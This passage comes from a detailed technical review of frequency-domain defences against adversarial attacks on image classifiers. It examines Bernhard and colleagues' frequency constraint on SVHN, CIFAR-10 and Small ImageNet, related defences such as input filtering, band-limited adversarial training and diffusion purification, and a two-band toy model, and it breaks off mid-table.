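On CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, adversarial accuracy was zero with either constraint alone, at every filter size. On SVHN, the low-frequency constraint gave an adversarial accuracy of 0.41 at size 6, where the low-pass version keeps 144 of 1,024 coefficients, and 0.0 at size 10, where it keeps 400. Changing the filter size on SVHN therefore made as much difference as changing the dataset. The paper reports only the best and worst results, so it is unclear whether accuracy declines gradually away from size 6 or whether that size is an isolated success.

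The combined constraint did worse than the low-frequency constraint alone on SVHN, but it produced some adversarial accuracy on the two datasets where the single constraints had failed. It was also sensitive to filter size, and its worst settings scored 0.0 on SVHN, 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and 0.0 on Small ImageNet.

In the best pair on each of the three datasets, the low-pass filter kept about a third of the frequency range in each direction (6 of 16, 5 of 16 and 40 of 112), and the high-pass filter started at roughly half the low-pass cutoff. Bernhard and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. The two filtered versions share a ring of middle frequencies, so a model can satisfy both constraints by relying on that ring alone. The two worst pairs on CIFAR-10 left a gap between the filters. The combined constraint might therefore work by favouring particular frequencies rather than by covering the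 whole spectrum, but with so few pairs the pattern could be chance, and one overlapping pair (10 and 4) scored 0.0 on SVHN.

The CIFAR-10 figures need some caution because they are reported inconsistently in two places, probably through misprints. The results table and Bernhard and colleagues' conference slides give (5, 3) as the pair that produced 0.12, but the paper's list of tested pairs has (6, 3). The same cell of the results table also gives 0.12 for the high-frequency constraint alone, while another table gives 0.0.

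Bernhard and colleagues suspected that high frequencies kept the low-frequency constraint from working on CIFAR-10. To check, they low-pass filtered the dataset at sizes 2, 4 and 10 and trained models on the filtered images, with the constraint at sizes 6, 8, 10 and 12. Some of these models reached an adversarial accuracy of up to 0.11 on the filtered images, which the researchers call slight but true robustness.

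In most of these combinations, however, the constraint has no effect. An image filtered at size 4 has no frequencies outside the size-6 square, so filtering it again at size 6 returns the same image and the penalty is zero. Of the twelve possible combinations, only the two that pair data filtered at size 10 with a constraint at size 6 or 8 give a penalty larger than rounding error. The paper does not identify the model that reached 0.11. Unless that model used one of these two combinations, the gain came from blurring the data rather than from the constraint.

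### Why SVHN and not CIFAR-10

Bernhard and colleagues' explanation is that the information a classifier needs lies mostly at low frequencies in SVHN and across the whole spectrum in CIFAR-10. They expect the low-frequency constraint to help when the model gets most of its useful information from low frequencies and is not disturbed by high-frequency noise.

The best evidence for the first condition comes from testing normally trained networks on filtered images. As the low-pass filter became harsher, accuracy fell more slowly on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, and high-pass filters reversed this difference. Networks trained from scratch on filtered images showed the same pattern, which matters because a network can fail on blurred images merely because it has never seen any. The average spectrum of the images is also consistent with this pattern, as it is narrow for SVHN and broad for CIFAR-10, although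 energy at a frequency may not help to tell the classes apart.

For the second condition, they added Yin and colleagues' wave-pattern noise, with an ℓ2 norm of 4, to 1,000 test images that each network had classified correctly. The CIFAR-10 network made errors at both low and high frequencies, while the SVHN network made errors only at low frequencies. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with harsher low-pass filters were less sensitive to high-frequency noise.

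The SVHN result is a little puzzling, because a constraint that teaches the network to ignore high frequencies seems redundant if the network already ignores high-frequency noise. Filter size may explain this. At size 10, the constraint acts only on the outer frequencies, to which the network was probably already insensitive, and adversarial accuracy was 0.0. At size 6, it also acts on middle frequencies, to which the network may still have been sensitive. An attacker would then have to use the lowest frequencies, where a faint change may not be enough to alter the thick strokes of a house number. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has tested it.

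A perturbation computed against one model often fools another, and a common explanation is that both models rely on the same fragile features. Bernhard and colleagues' other evidence comes from this transfer. They computed perturbations with DIM, a 40-step attack that randomly transforms the image at most of its steps to improve transfer. They then tested perturbations made against a normal network on networks trained on filtered images, and vice versa.

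Adversarial perturbations transferred less well between the normal network and the low-pass networks, in both directions, as the filter became harsher. Bernhard and colleagues infer that the features these networks share are mostly robust. Perturbations from the normal network fooled the high-pass networks, reducing their accuracy to about 0.1 on CIFAR-10, 0.2 on SVHN and 0.5 on Small ImageNet. Perturbations from the high-pass networks had less effect on the normal network as the filter became stricter, so an attack confined to the highest frequencies is weak.

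The inference about robust features is doubtful. The low-pass networks' first layer is a filter that removes most of any perturbation from the normal network. Bernhard and colleagues found that such perturbations were spread almost evenly over the spectrum on CIFAR-10, so a filter of size 6 would let through about 14% of their energy. This would reduce transfer even if the shared features were fragile. The filter does not explain the weak transfer from the low-pass networks to the normal one, but networks trained on different images may have learned different weaknesses. Huang and colleagues' low-pass models used only low frequencies and had almost no adversarial accuracy, which is further evidence against low-frequency features being robust in themselves.

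The transfer experiments may reveal something about low frequencies, but they cannot explain why the constraint worked on SVHN and failed on CIFAR-10, because Bernhard and colleagues observed similar transfer behaviour on all three datasets. That explanation has to rest on the filtering and noise experiments alone.

### Adding the constraints to adversarial training

Bernhard and colleagues also combined the constraints with adversarial training. As usual, the attacker computes $\delta$ to maximise the cross-entropy. The model then trains on the attacked image with the full loss, $L^{freq}_{i,j}(\theta, x+\delta, y)$. They tried twelve settings on each of CIFAR-10 and SVHN, some of which appear below.

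| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 adversarial | SVHN clean | SVHN adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.54 |
| + low-frequency constraint, size 10 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| + high-frequency constraint, size 6 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| + both, low-pass 10, high-pass 4 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| + both, low-pass 2, high-pass 10 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

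The best gains were from 0.54 to 0.66 on SVHN and from 0.55 to 0.61 on CIFAR-10. In the text, Bernhard and colleagues say they count only gains from settings that lower clean accuracy by at most 0.1%, and they report the CIFAR-10 gain as 0.06. But the setting that reached 0.61 lowered clean accuracy from 0.84 to 0.80. In their slides, they report a fairer figure of 5 points, for the high-frequency constraint at size 6, which left clean accuracy at 0.84. The SVHN setting lowered clean accuracy by one point, so the 0.1% limit may be a typo for 0.01.

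Adding adversarial training changed which settings helped. On SVHN, the pair (10, 4) scored 0.0 without adversarial training and 0.66 with it. On CIFAR-10, the high-frequency constraint was useless alone, but combined with adversarial training it gave the best gain at equal clean accuracy. Bernhard and colleagues think this is because adversarial training already makes a model rely more on low frequencies, so the constraint acts on a different kind of model. If so, the right constraint depends on the rest of the defence as well as on the data.

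Frequency may have little to do with these gains. All twelve settings raised adversarial accuracy on SVHN, and eleven did on CIFAR-10 (the other left it unchanged), even though some constraints pushed the model towards low frequencies and others towards high ones. Training a model to give similar scores to an image and an altered copy may help whatever the alteration is. A control could test this by removing randomly chosen frequencies from the copy, like the random masks that Sharma and colleagues used for attacks. Choosing the best of twelve results also probably overstates the gain a new run would show.

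### What differed besides the data

SVHN and CIFAR-10 had the same image size, number of classes and budget, but Bernhard and colleagues used a network modelled on VGG for SVHN and a WideResNet for CIFAR-10. For Small ImageNet, whose images are seven times as wide, they used MobileNetV2, a compact design. Every comparison between datasets is therefore also a comparison between architectures. Maiya and colleagues' check with two architectures makes this less likely to matter, but they measured perturbation gradients and did not use this loss.

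The strength of the penalty is also unknown, because the paper leaves $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to a code repository, along with the number of PGD steps. Even with equal weights, the constraint would differ in strength between two datasets, since blurring changes an image of a house number less than it changes a photograph of a frog.

Two of the paper's results suggest that the data matter. With the same SVHN network and attack, changing only the filter size raised adversarial accuracy from 0.0 to 0.41, so the architecture alone did not produce the 0.41. Adversarial training alone gave almost the same adversarial accuracy on SVHN (0.54) as on CIFAR-10 (0.55), so SVHN does not seem to make every defence look effective.

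The strength of the attack is a bigger concern, because adversarial accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The success on SVHN is therefore provisional, while the failures on CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet would stand under a stronger attack. If such an attack also reduced the 0.41 on SVHN to zero, the results would be evidence that the defence fails on every dataset tested, rather than that its success depends on the dataset.

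This has happened before with a very similar penalty. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed several ways of making a model give similar scores to pairs of images. They reported that one version, which pairs only unaltered images, was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained such models again and tested them with stronger attacks. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 62.4% under PGD with default settings to 4.1% with larger steps, 200 rounds and 10,000 random starting points, while the accuracy of an adversarially trained model fell only from 95.2% to 88.0%. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a model trained with a related penalty on the size of the scores fell from 27.0% to 1.7%. The penalties had filled the loss surface with local maxima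 where PGD got stuck, which is a form of gradient masking.

In the same experiments, the clean-pairing model's accuracy under default PGD was 62.4% on MNIST and 2.8% on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budgets and networks differed, but the pattern looks much like the one Bernhard and colleagues found, with respectable accuracy on digits and almost none on CIFAR-10. Gradient masking can evidently depend on the dataset too.

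The SVHN result could still be correct. Bernhard and colleagues' penalty pairs an image with a filtered copy of itself, which makes more sense than pairing it with an unrelated image, and they followed published guidelines for detecting gradient masking. But the gain would probably be smaller under a stronger attack. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Frequency Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, added a different penalty to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which compares the model's outputs for clean and attacked images. With weight averaging in both cases, the penalty raised accuracy from 55.18% to 60.12% under PGD but only from 52.25% to 54.35% under AutoAttack. If the gains in Bernhard and colleagues' adversarially trained models shrank by as much, about two points would remain on CIFAR-10.

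A cleaner experiment would train one architecture on SVHN and CIFAR-10 with the same schedule and number of training images, use the same range of $\lambda$ on both, and repeat every run with several random seeds. It would report all the filter sizes, include the random-frequency control, and use both AutoAttack and an adaptive attack aimed at the frequencies that the constraint does not cover. Even then, SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ in much more than their spectra; digits, for example, are simpler shapes than animals. Changing the frequency content within a single dataset, as Bernhard and colleagues began to do with blurred CIFAR-10, would isolate the effect of frequency, provided the constraint's filter is harsher than the one applied to the data.

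### Later tests of the idea

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the study with AutoAttack or newer models. Maiya et al. and Huang et al. cite it but test other things. *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias* (Bu, Huang and Cui, 2023) concludes that the settings of a low-pass filter used as a defence have to be adapted to each dataset, and then evaluates its own method.

Comparisons between existing models give some support to the underlying idea that models relying on low frequencies are harder to attack. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) reports that, up to a point, a stronger low-frequency bias is associated with better adversarial robustness on ImageNet. But such comparisons cannot show that the bias causes the robustness, because adversarial training produces both.

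Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested directly whether frequency bias causes robustness. They trained ResNet-18 on 50 ImageNet categories with a fixed recipe and varied only the frequency bias, using five random seeds per condition. They induced the bias by replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions in which they had scrambled the phases outside a chosen band, rather than by adding a penalty. Scrambling preserves the energy at every frequency but destroys the image content outside that band. They then attacked the models with PGD at budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

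Models biased towards low frequencies were about as robust as the unbiased ones or slightly more so. Models biased towards 28 to 56 cycles per image, the middle band that people seem to need most for recognising objects, were less robust, and a stronger bias made them worse. A bias towards both that band and the lowest frequencies was also harmful. The perturbation spectra confirmed that training had shifted the models towards the intended bands, so a failed manipulation does not explain the weak results. Shao and colleagues found no gain when they used ordinary filtered images instead of phase scrambling.

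They had good reason to expect more, because in an earlier set of models, trained to match recordings of activity in the human visual cortex, robustness correlated closely with the share of perturbation energy in the middle band (a rank correlation of 0.98). But forcing other models towards the same band had the opposite effect to the one the correlation suggested. The brain-matched models had also gained more robustness than the low-frequency models, with much smaller shifts in frequency. Shao and colleagues conclude that frequency reliance is mostly a by-product of whatever makes a model robust.

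This seems to conflict with Bernhard and colleagues' 0.36 on Small ImageNet. The frequencies that their two filtered versions shared run from about 20 to 40 cycles per image in each direction, which overlaps the band that Shao and colleagues found harmful. The methods differ enough that both results could be right, and both depend on PGD. Shao and colleagues also used a single dataset, so their results do not show whether a low-frequency bias would have a larger effect on images like SVHN's. They did all their training on one consumer graphics card, so cost is unlikely to explain why no one has run that comparison.

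## Other defences that act on frequency

The penalty that Bernhard and colleagues tested changed only the training loss, not the image or the network. Other researchers have filtered the image before it enters the model, restricted adversarial training to chosen frequencies, reweighted frequencies inside the network, or penalised differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images. Nearly all of these defences require choosing a cutoff or a weight, and a choice that works well on one dataset may work badly on another.

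### Filtering the input

The simplest approach leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans up its input. Gaussian blur shrinks the high-frequency coefficients of the whole image. JPEG compression splits the image into 8×8 blocks, takes the cosine transform of each block, divides every coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are usually larger for high frequencies, and a quality setting scales them. With a step of 10, coefficients of 13 and 14 both decode to 10, so a perturbation that adds 1 disappears. But a perturbation that adds 3 turns 13 into 16, which decodes to 20, so compression increases the perturbation from 3 to 10.

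Huang and colleagues (2022) measured how well a low-pass filter defends against an attacker who does not expect one. They attacked a normally trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 steps of PGD, then filtered the attacked images.

| Frequencies kept | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 32×32 (no filter) | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| 28×28 | 92.9% | 2.2% |
| 24×24 | 90.8% | 23.2% |
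| 20×20 | 80.7% | 39.3% |
| 16×16 | 50.7% | 32.2% |

The best of these filters corrected the classification of 39% of the attacked images but lowered clean accuracy by 14 points. A harsher filter caused more errors than it corrected. For an adversarially trained model, the same filters changed accuracy under attack by less than a point, presumably because the perturbations against that model were already at low frequencies.

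The cutoff has to suit the data. In their 2023 paper, Huang and colleagues measured the clean accuracy of normally trained networks on filtered images from three datasets. Keeping five-eighths of the frequency range in each direction lowered accuracy by 14 points on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 27 on TinyImageNet, where it was only 60% without filtering.

Filtering fails against an adaptive attack because the attacker can treat the filter as the first layer of the model. If $B$ is the filter, the defended system computes $f(Bx)$, and the chain rule gives

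$$\nabla_x L(f(Bx)) = B^\top \, \nabla_z L(f(z)) \quad \text{at } z = Bx$$

For a filter that keeps some frequencies and deletes the rest, $B^\top = B$, so the attacker's gradient is also filtered. PGD on the whole system therefore targets the frequencies the filter keeps, much as DCT-PGD does, even if the attacker doesn't consider frequency. The sign step still puts some of the perturbation into the deleted frequencies, where it has no effect.

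JPEG compression is slightly harder to attack because its rounding step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the gradient vanishes. Attackers usually get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real compression in the forward pass but treats rounding as the identity function when computing the gradient. The 39% in the table therefore measures protection against an attacker who does not know about the filter.

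### Adversarial training within a frequency band

Adversarial training at least faces an attacker who knows the model. Maiya and colleagues kept that feature but restricted the perturbations to a chosen set of frequencies $f$:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta_f\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta_f, y)$$

They generated $\delta_f$ with DCT-PGD. They first trained one model for each of four equal bands, then 64 models per dataset, one for each frequency, and attacked every model at every frequency. On CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet, models were robust to attacks at the frequency they had trained on. Training at middle or high frequencies also made models robust to attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training at low frequencies made them robust to a narrower range. The leak in the ℓ∞ step may account for some of this spread.

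These results correct a claim by Yin and colleagues that training on low-frequency noise does not help against such noise. Maiya and colleagues point out that Yin and colleagues used non-adversarial noise. Low-frequency training did help on all three datasets when the perturbations were adversarial.

They next gave the four bands unequal shares of the budget, from $\varepsilon/4$ up to $\varepsilon$. The model trained with the largest share at low frequencies behaved most like one with ordinary adversarial training. The one with the largest share at high frequencies had better clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10.

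To study this trade-off, they divided the spectrum into a low half (frequencies 0 to 31) and a high half (32 to 63) and mixed the two in each training step:

$$\delta = \lambda \, \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{LF}) + (1-\lambda) \, \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L_{HF})$$

Here $\nabla_x L_{LF}$ and $\nabla_x L_{HF}$ are the gradients restricted to each half, and $\lambda$ is the weight on low frequencies. They trained ten models with different values of $\lambda$. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, more weight on low frequencies raised robustness and lowered clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then collapsed.

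Their explanation is that high frequencies matter a great deal for robustness on CIFAR-10, so a model trained on very few high-frequency perturbations remains vulnerable to them. ImageNet contrasts only partly with CIFAR-10, because robustness on ImageNet also fell steeply at $\lambda = 0.9$. Maiya and colleagues attribute this drop to frequencies 32 to 48, which matter for ImageNet and fall just inside the high half. So the datasets seem to differ mainly in how far $\lambda$ can rise before robustness suffers. This also helps explain the experiment with unequal shares, where the training that favoured low frequencies still included some high-frequency perturbations.

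In this formula, $\lambda$ changes the size of the step as well as its frequencies, which complicates the comparison. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the two terms cancel wherever their signs disagree, and those pixel values do not change. If the signs disagree half the time, the average step size is $0.5\alpha$ at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $0.9\alpha$ at $\lambda = 0.9$. Training against stronger attacks may therefore explain some of the rise in robustness, but it can't explain the fall at high $\lambda$. Maiya and colleagues plot the results with a different vertical scale for each dataset, so the shapes of the curves are easier to compare than their sizes.

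### Reweighting frequencies inside the network

Bu and colleagues wanted a defence that did not need retuning for each dataset. They also objected that filtering an image permanently removes detail. Their frequency preference control module instead acts on feature maps, the grids of numbers passed between a network's layers. The module processes a feature map $x$ as follows.

1. Take the Fourier transform of $x$, multiply it by a smooth low-pass filter and transform back, which gives the low-frequency part $\hat{x}$.
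2. Use a small trained layer to compute a weight $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1 for each channel of $x$.
3. Pass on $\alpha \hat{x} + (1-\alpha)(x - \hat{x})$ instead of $x$.

At $\alpha = 0.75$, low frequencies count three times as much as high ones, but the high ones remain. Bu and colleagues found that high-frequency content builds up through a convolutional network and peaks at the last layer of each stage (a group of layers that work at the same resolution), so they put the module at the ends of stages. They used adversarial training on the module and network together, gradually lowering the filter's cutoff from a half to an eighth of the spectrum. The module adds only 1,360 parameters to a ResNet-18. Every step has a usable gradient, so attacks such as PGD and AutoAttack can compute gradients through the module.

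It is less clear whether the module adapts to the dataset. In a WideResNet trained with it, $\alpha$ averaged 0.69, 0.70 and 0.77 in the three stages and hardly varied from one image to the next. Bu and colleagues conclude that the module changes the model's general preference rather than responding to the data. They do not compare the learned weights on two datasets, which would show whether training adapts them. They tested different cutoffs and weights only on CIFAR-10, where the cutoff made little difference, with three fixed values giving between 49.1% and 50.1% accuracy under AutoAttack.

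One of those tests also raises a doubt about the mechanism. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.5, the module outputs $x/2$ and favours no frequency. That model scored 53.9% under PGD, compared with 54.8% for the learned weights. The baseline without the module appears to be the ResNet-18 trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and adversarial errors, and it scored 52.5%. More than half of the gain therefore occurred without favouring any frequency. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$, which strongly favours high frequencies, also beat the baseline, at 53.2%. Halving the features might affect training in some other way, or the runs may have differed for reasons unrelated to the module.

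### Aligning outputs for clean and attacked images

Huang and colleagues' frequency regularisation (2022) and spectral alignment regularisation (2023) are essentially the same penalty, added to adversarial training:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) + \lambda \, \| \mathcal{F}(f(x)) - \mathcal{F}(f(x+\delta)) \|_1$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, and the penalty sums the absolute differences in the real and imaginary parts. Since $f(x)$ is the model's list of scores, the transform on CIFAR-10 applies to ten numbers, not to an image. Its "frequencies" describe how the scores vary from one class to the next, such as from airplane to automobile to bird. Reordering the classes would generally change the penalty, even though it would not change what the model recognises.

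If the penalty used squared differences, the transform would only multiply it by a constant, because it preserves the sum of squares up to scale. The result would be the logit matching that Kannan and colleagues proposed. Huang and colleagues did find absolute differences more effective than an ℓ2 distance on CIFAR-10, so the transform may contribute something, but nothing related to spatial frequency. In *Phase-shifted Adversarial Training* (2023), Kim, Kim and colleagues used "frequency" in yet another sense, to mean how rapidly a network's output changes as its input varies. Their defence chooses frequencies at random during training, and they did test it with an attack designed around that random choice, which lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 61.5% to 59.5%.

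On CIFAR-10, the 2022 penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points with weight averaging. Without averaging, the gain was only about 0.6 points, and clean accuracy fell from 84.6% to 80.6%.

The penalty probably lowers clean accuracy by pulling the outputs for clean images towards the worse outputs for attacked ones. The 2023 paper supports this explanation. It introduced a version that takes the clean outputs from an averaged copy of the network, which the penalty cannot change, and the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 shrank from 5.0 points to 0.5. Bu and colleagues instead attribute the loss to filtering the input images, but they seem to have misread Huang and colleagues, who filtered images only to analyse their models.

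The abstract of the 2023 paper reports gains of 1.14 to 3.87 points over adversarial training. The lowest gain is on TinyImageNet under the Carlini-Wagner attack and the highest is on CIFAR-100 under 50-step PGD, so the two ends of the range differ in both dataset and attack. Under AutoAttack alone, the gains run from 1.30 to 2.32 points. The weight $\lambda$ again depended on the dataset. Huang and colleagues used 0.1 on the CIFAR datasets (0.15 with the averaged copy) and 0.05 on TinyImageNet.

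### Gains across datasets

Bu et al. and Huang et al. both tested ResNet-18 with AutoAttack at 8/255 on several datasets, so their gains can be compared. The table shows how many percentage points of adversarial accuracy each method adds to an existing form of adversarial training. One such form, AWP, also perturbs the model's weights during training. Imagenette consists of ten easy ImageNet classes, here at 160×160 pixels.

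| Method added | Baseline | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Larger images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency preference control | Adversarial training | 1.84 | 2.82 | 1.2 (Imagenette) |
| Frequency preference control | TRADES | 0.38 | 2.24 | 0.5 (Imagenette) |
| Spectral alignment, averaged copy | Adversarial training | 1.97 | 2.29 | 1.30 (TinyImageNet) |
| Spectral alignment, averaged copy | TRADES | 0.54 | 1.60 | 1.39 (TinyImageNet) |
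| Spectral alignment, averaged copy | AWP | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.27 (TinyImageNet) |

Both methods improve robustness on all of these datasets, whereas Bernhard and colleagues' low-frequency constraint worked on SVHN but did nothing on CIFAR-10. The obvious explanation is that adversarial training provides most of the robustness here and already works on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, for example, it raises ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0% to about 48%, and either method then adds about two points.

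Both methods help most on CIFAR-100, so the dataset has some effect, but it is small, and the baseline matters about as much. On CIFAR-10, spectral alignment adds 1.97 points to plain adversarial training but only 0.24 to AWP, which is small enough to be noise. Architecture also matters. On CIFAR-100, the frequency module adds 2.82 points with a ResNet-18 but only 0.42 with a WideResNet. Neither paper tested SVHN, where the benefit of a low-frequency preference should be easiest to see.

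### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved towards purification, which uses a generative model to clean an image before classifying it. A diffusion purifier adds enough random noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then removes the noise in many small steps, using what it has learned about natural images. Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* that the noise also masks the image's own low frequencies. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) provides some independent support, reporting that a purifier called GridPure significantly altered low-frequency bands, while resizing an image mainly affected high ones.

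Pei and colleagues' method, FreqPure, restores low-frequency information at every denoising step. It copies the low-frequency amplitudes (the strengths of the stripe patterns) from the attacked image and keeps the low-frequency phases (the positions of the stripes) within a set distance of that image's phases. The user chooses this distance, the amount of noise and two frequency cutoffs. *MANI-Pure* (2025) uses the same step and adds noise that varies with the image's spectrum.

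FreqPure relies on the claim that perturbations damage an image more at higher frequencies, which Pei and colleagues observed across several models and attacks. Even a perturbation with equal energy at every frequency would be expected to damage phase in this way, because photographs have little energy at high frequencies and the same disturbance therefore shifts the phase further there. Copying low frequencies can still be unsafe, because if an attacker changed low-frequency amplitudes, FreqPure would restore the change at every step.

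On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the accuracy of a WideResNet protected by FreqPure depends heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Accuracy with FreqPure |
|---|---|
| BPDA, averaged over random runs | 89.1% |
| AutoAttack | 77.4% |
| PGD, 200 steps | 59.4% |

FreqPure's accuracy is 18 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the harder test. Purification is random and takes many steps, which makes its gradients hard to compute, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that this hampers evaluation. Since every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the lower figure, 59.4% under PGD, is the one to use. An adversarially trained model of the same design in their comparison scored 65.9% under PGD and 63.4% under AutoAttack, so even its lower score was above 59.4%. Its clean accuracy was 88.5%, compared with 92.2% for FreqPure.

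The order reverses on ImageNet. With a budget of 4/255, FreqPure scored 59.8% and the best adversarially trained model 39.1%. But Pei and colleagues used only PGD there, with 20 steps instead of 200, on a sample of 512 images. The reversal could come from a real difference between the datasets or from the weaker attack. Pei and colleagues name SVHN as a third test set, but their main results tables cover only CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

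The premise may suit ImageNet less well. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compared the spectra of PGD perturbations and found that a normally trained ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. The perturbations for the ImageNet model stood out at middle frequencies instead.

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) uses frequency to defend against both small pixel changes under a norm budget and colour shifts across the whole picture. Training on both kinds of attack tends to improve robustness to one and reduce robustness to the other. TaFD groups known attacks by their spectra and trains a small classifier to recognise the group. It then sends each image to a part of the network with its own frequency mask. Xie and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet with two architectures.

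On CIFAR-100, TaFD scored 13.6% under APGD, the version of PGD used in AutoAttack, and 37.4% under a colour attack called ACE. A rival defence trained against APGD alone scored 25.5% under APGD and 2.9% under ACE, and a second rival scored 4.7% and 30.3%. TaFD has the highest average and the highest worst-case score of the three, but its APGD score is just over half that of the defence trained against APGD alone. Xie and colleagues used BPDA to get gradients past the hard choice between parts of the network, so the attack took the defence into account.

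TaFD sorts attacks on the assumption that norm-bounded perturbations sit at higher frequencies than colour shifts. The two kinds separate clearly on CIFAR-100, but they may be harder to tell apart on TinyImageNet, where Maiya and colleagues found perturbation gradients at low to middle frequencies even before adversarial training. An attacker could also try to make a pixel perturbation look like a colour shift, so that TaFD sends the image to the wrong part of the network.

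## Why the data decide what a defence achieves

The same frequency constraint apparently made models harder to attack on SVHN but had no effect on CIFAR-10. A simple setup with two frequency bands and Gaussian noise is enough to reproduce this kind of difference.

### A two-band model

Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, the strength $x_L$ of a low-frequency band and the strength $x_H$ of a high-frequency band. The two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, are equally common. Each band's value is $y \cdot a$ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, where $a$ is the band's signal. The attacker may shift each band by up to $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Dataset B is dataset A with the bands swapped.

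| Dataset | Low signal | Low noise | High signal | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.025 | 1 | 0.5 |

The signal is twice the noise in every band, so either band predicts the label equally well when nobody interferes. A linear classifier computes the score $w_L x_L + w_H x_H$ and answers with its sign. To do the most damage, the attacker moves each band by 0.1 against its weight, which costs the score $0.1(|w_L| + |w_H|)$. The adversarial accuracy is therefore

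$$\Phi\left(\frac{w_L a_L + w_H a_H - \varepsilon(|w_L| + |w_H|)}{\sqrt{w_L^2\sigma_L^2 + w_H^2\sigma_H^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the clean accuracy.

When there is no attacker, the best classifier weights each band by $a/\sigma^2$. On dataset A this gives $1/0.25 = 4$ for the low band and $0.05/0.000625 = 80$ for the high band. The average score is $4 + 4 = 8$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.83$, so the clean accuracy is $\Phi(2.83)$, or 99.8%. The attacker subtracts $0.1 \times 84 = 8.4$ from the average score, and 8 of that comes through the faint high band. This leaves an average of −0.4 and an adversarial accuracy of $\Phi(-0.14)$, about 44%.

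A classifier that uses only the low band has an accuracy of $\Phi(1/0.5) = \Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, on clean images from A, and $\Phi(0.9/0.5) = \Phi(1.8)$, or 96.4%, under attack. Its clean accuracy on B is the same, $\Phi(0.05/0.025) = \Phi(2)$. But the attacker's 0.1 is twice the signal in that band on B, so its accuracy under attack is $\Phi(-0.05/0.025) = \Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%.

| Classifier | Clean, A and B | Adversarial, A | Adversarial, B |
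|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 99.8% | 44% | 44% |
| High band's weight halved | 99.6% | 76% | 16% |
| Low band only | 97.7% | 96.4% | 2.3% |

What a defence achieves depends on how each band's signal compares with the attacker's budget. Clean accuracy doesn't predict the result, since each classifier has the same clean accuracy on both datasets, and the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't predict it either.

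Real constraints reduce a model's use of the other band but don't eliminate it, as in the middle row, where the high band keeps half its usual weight. The effect has the same direction but is smaller. Whether a constraint helps also depends on the budget. At 0.04 instead of 0.1, the unconstrained classifier keeps 95% accuracy on both datasets, and dropping the high band raises accuracy by only two points on A and lowers it by about 30 on B.

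The model predicts that the wrong constraint reduces adversarial accuracy. Bernhard and colleagues could not have seen this on CIFAR-10, because undefended models already have almost no adversarial accuracy there. CIFAR-10 also doesn't match dataset B cleanly, because its useful information is spread over the whole spectrum.

### Useful features that break easily

The high band of dataset A is what *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) calls a useful, non-robust feature. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is positive, and robustly useful if this average stays positive after an attacker has lowered $y f(x)$ as far as the budget allows. Both bands of A have a usefulness of 0.89. Under attack, the low band falls to 0.80 and the high band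 to −0.89, which means the high band points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses only unattacked images, on which the two bands are equally useful, so it does not favour either one.

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the perturbations allowed. With a budget of 0.04, the high band would count as robust, so sorting a dataset's features into robust and non-robust ones requires fixing a perturbation family first.

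Ilyas and colleagues wanted to show that real datasets contain such features. They took a training image, chose a wrong class $t$, and added a small perturbation that made a normally trained model classify the image as $t$. They labelled the perturbed image $t$ and repeated this for the whole training set. To a person, a cat labelled "dog" still looks like a cat. They then trained a new model on these images and tested it on unmodified images with correct labels.

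| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
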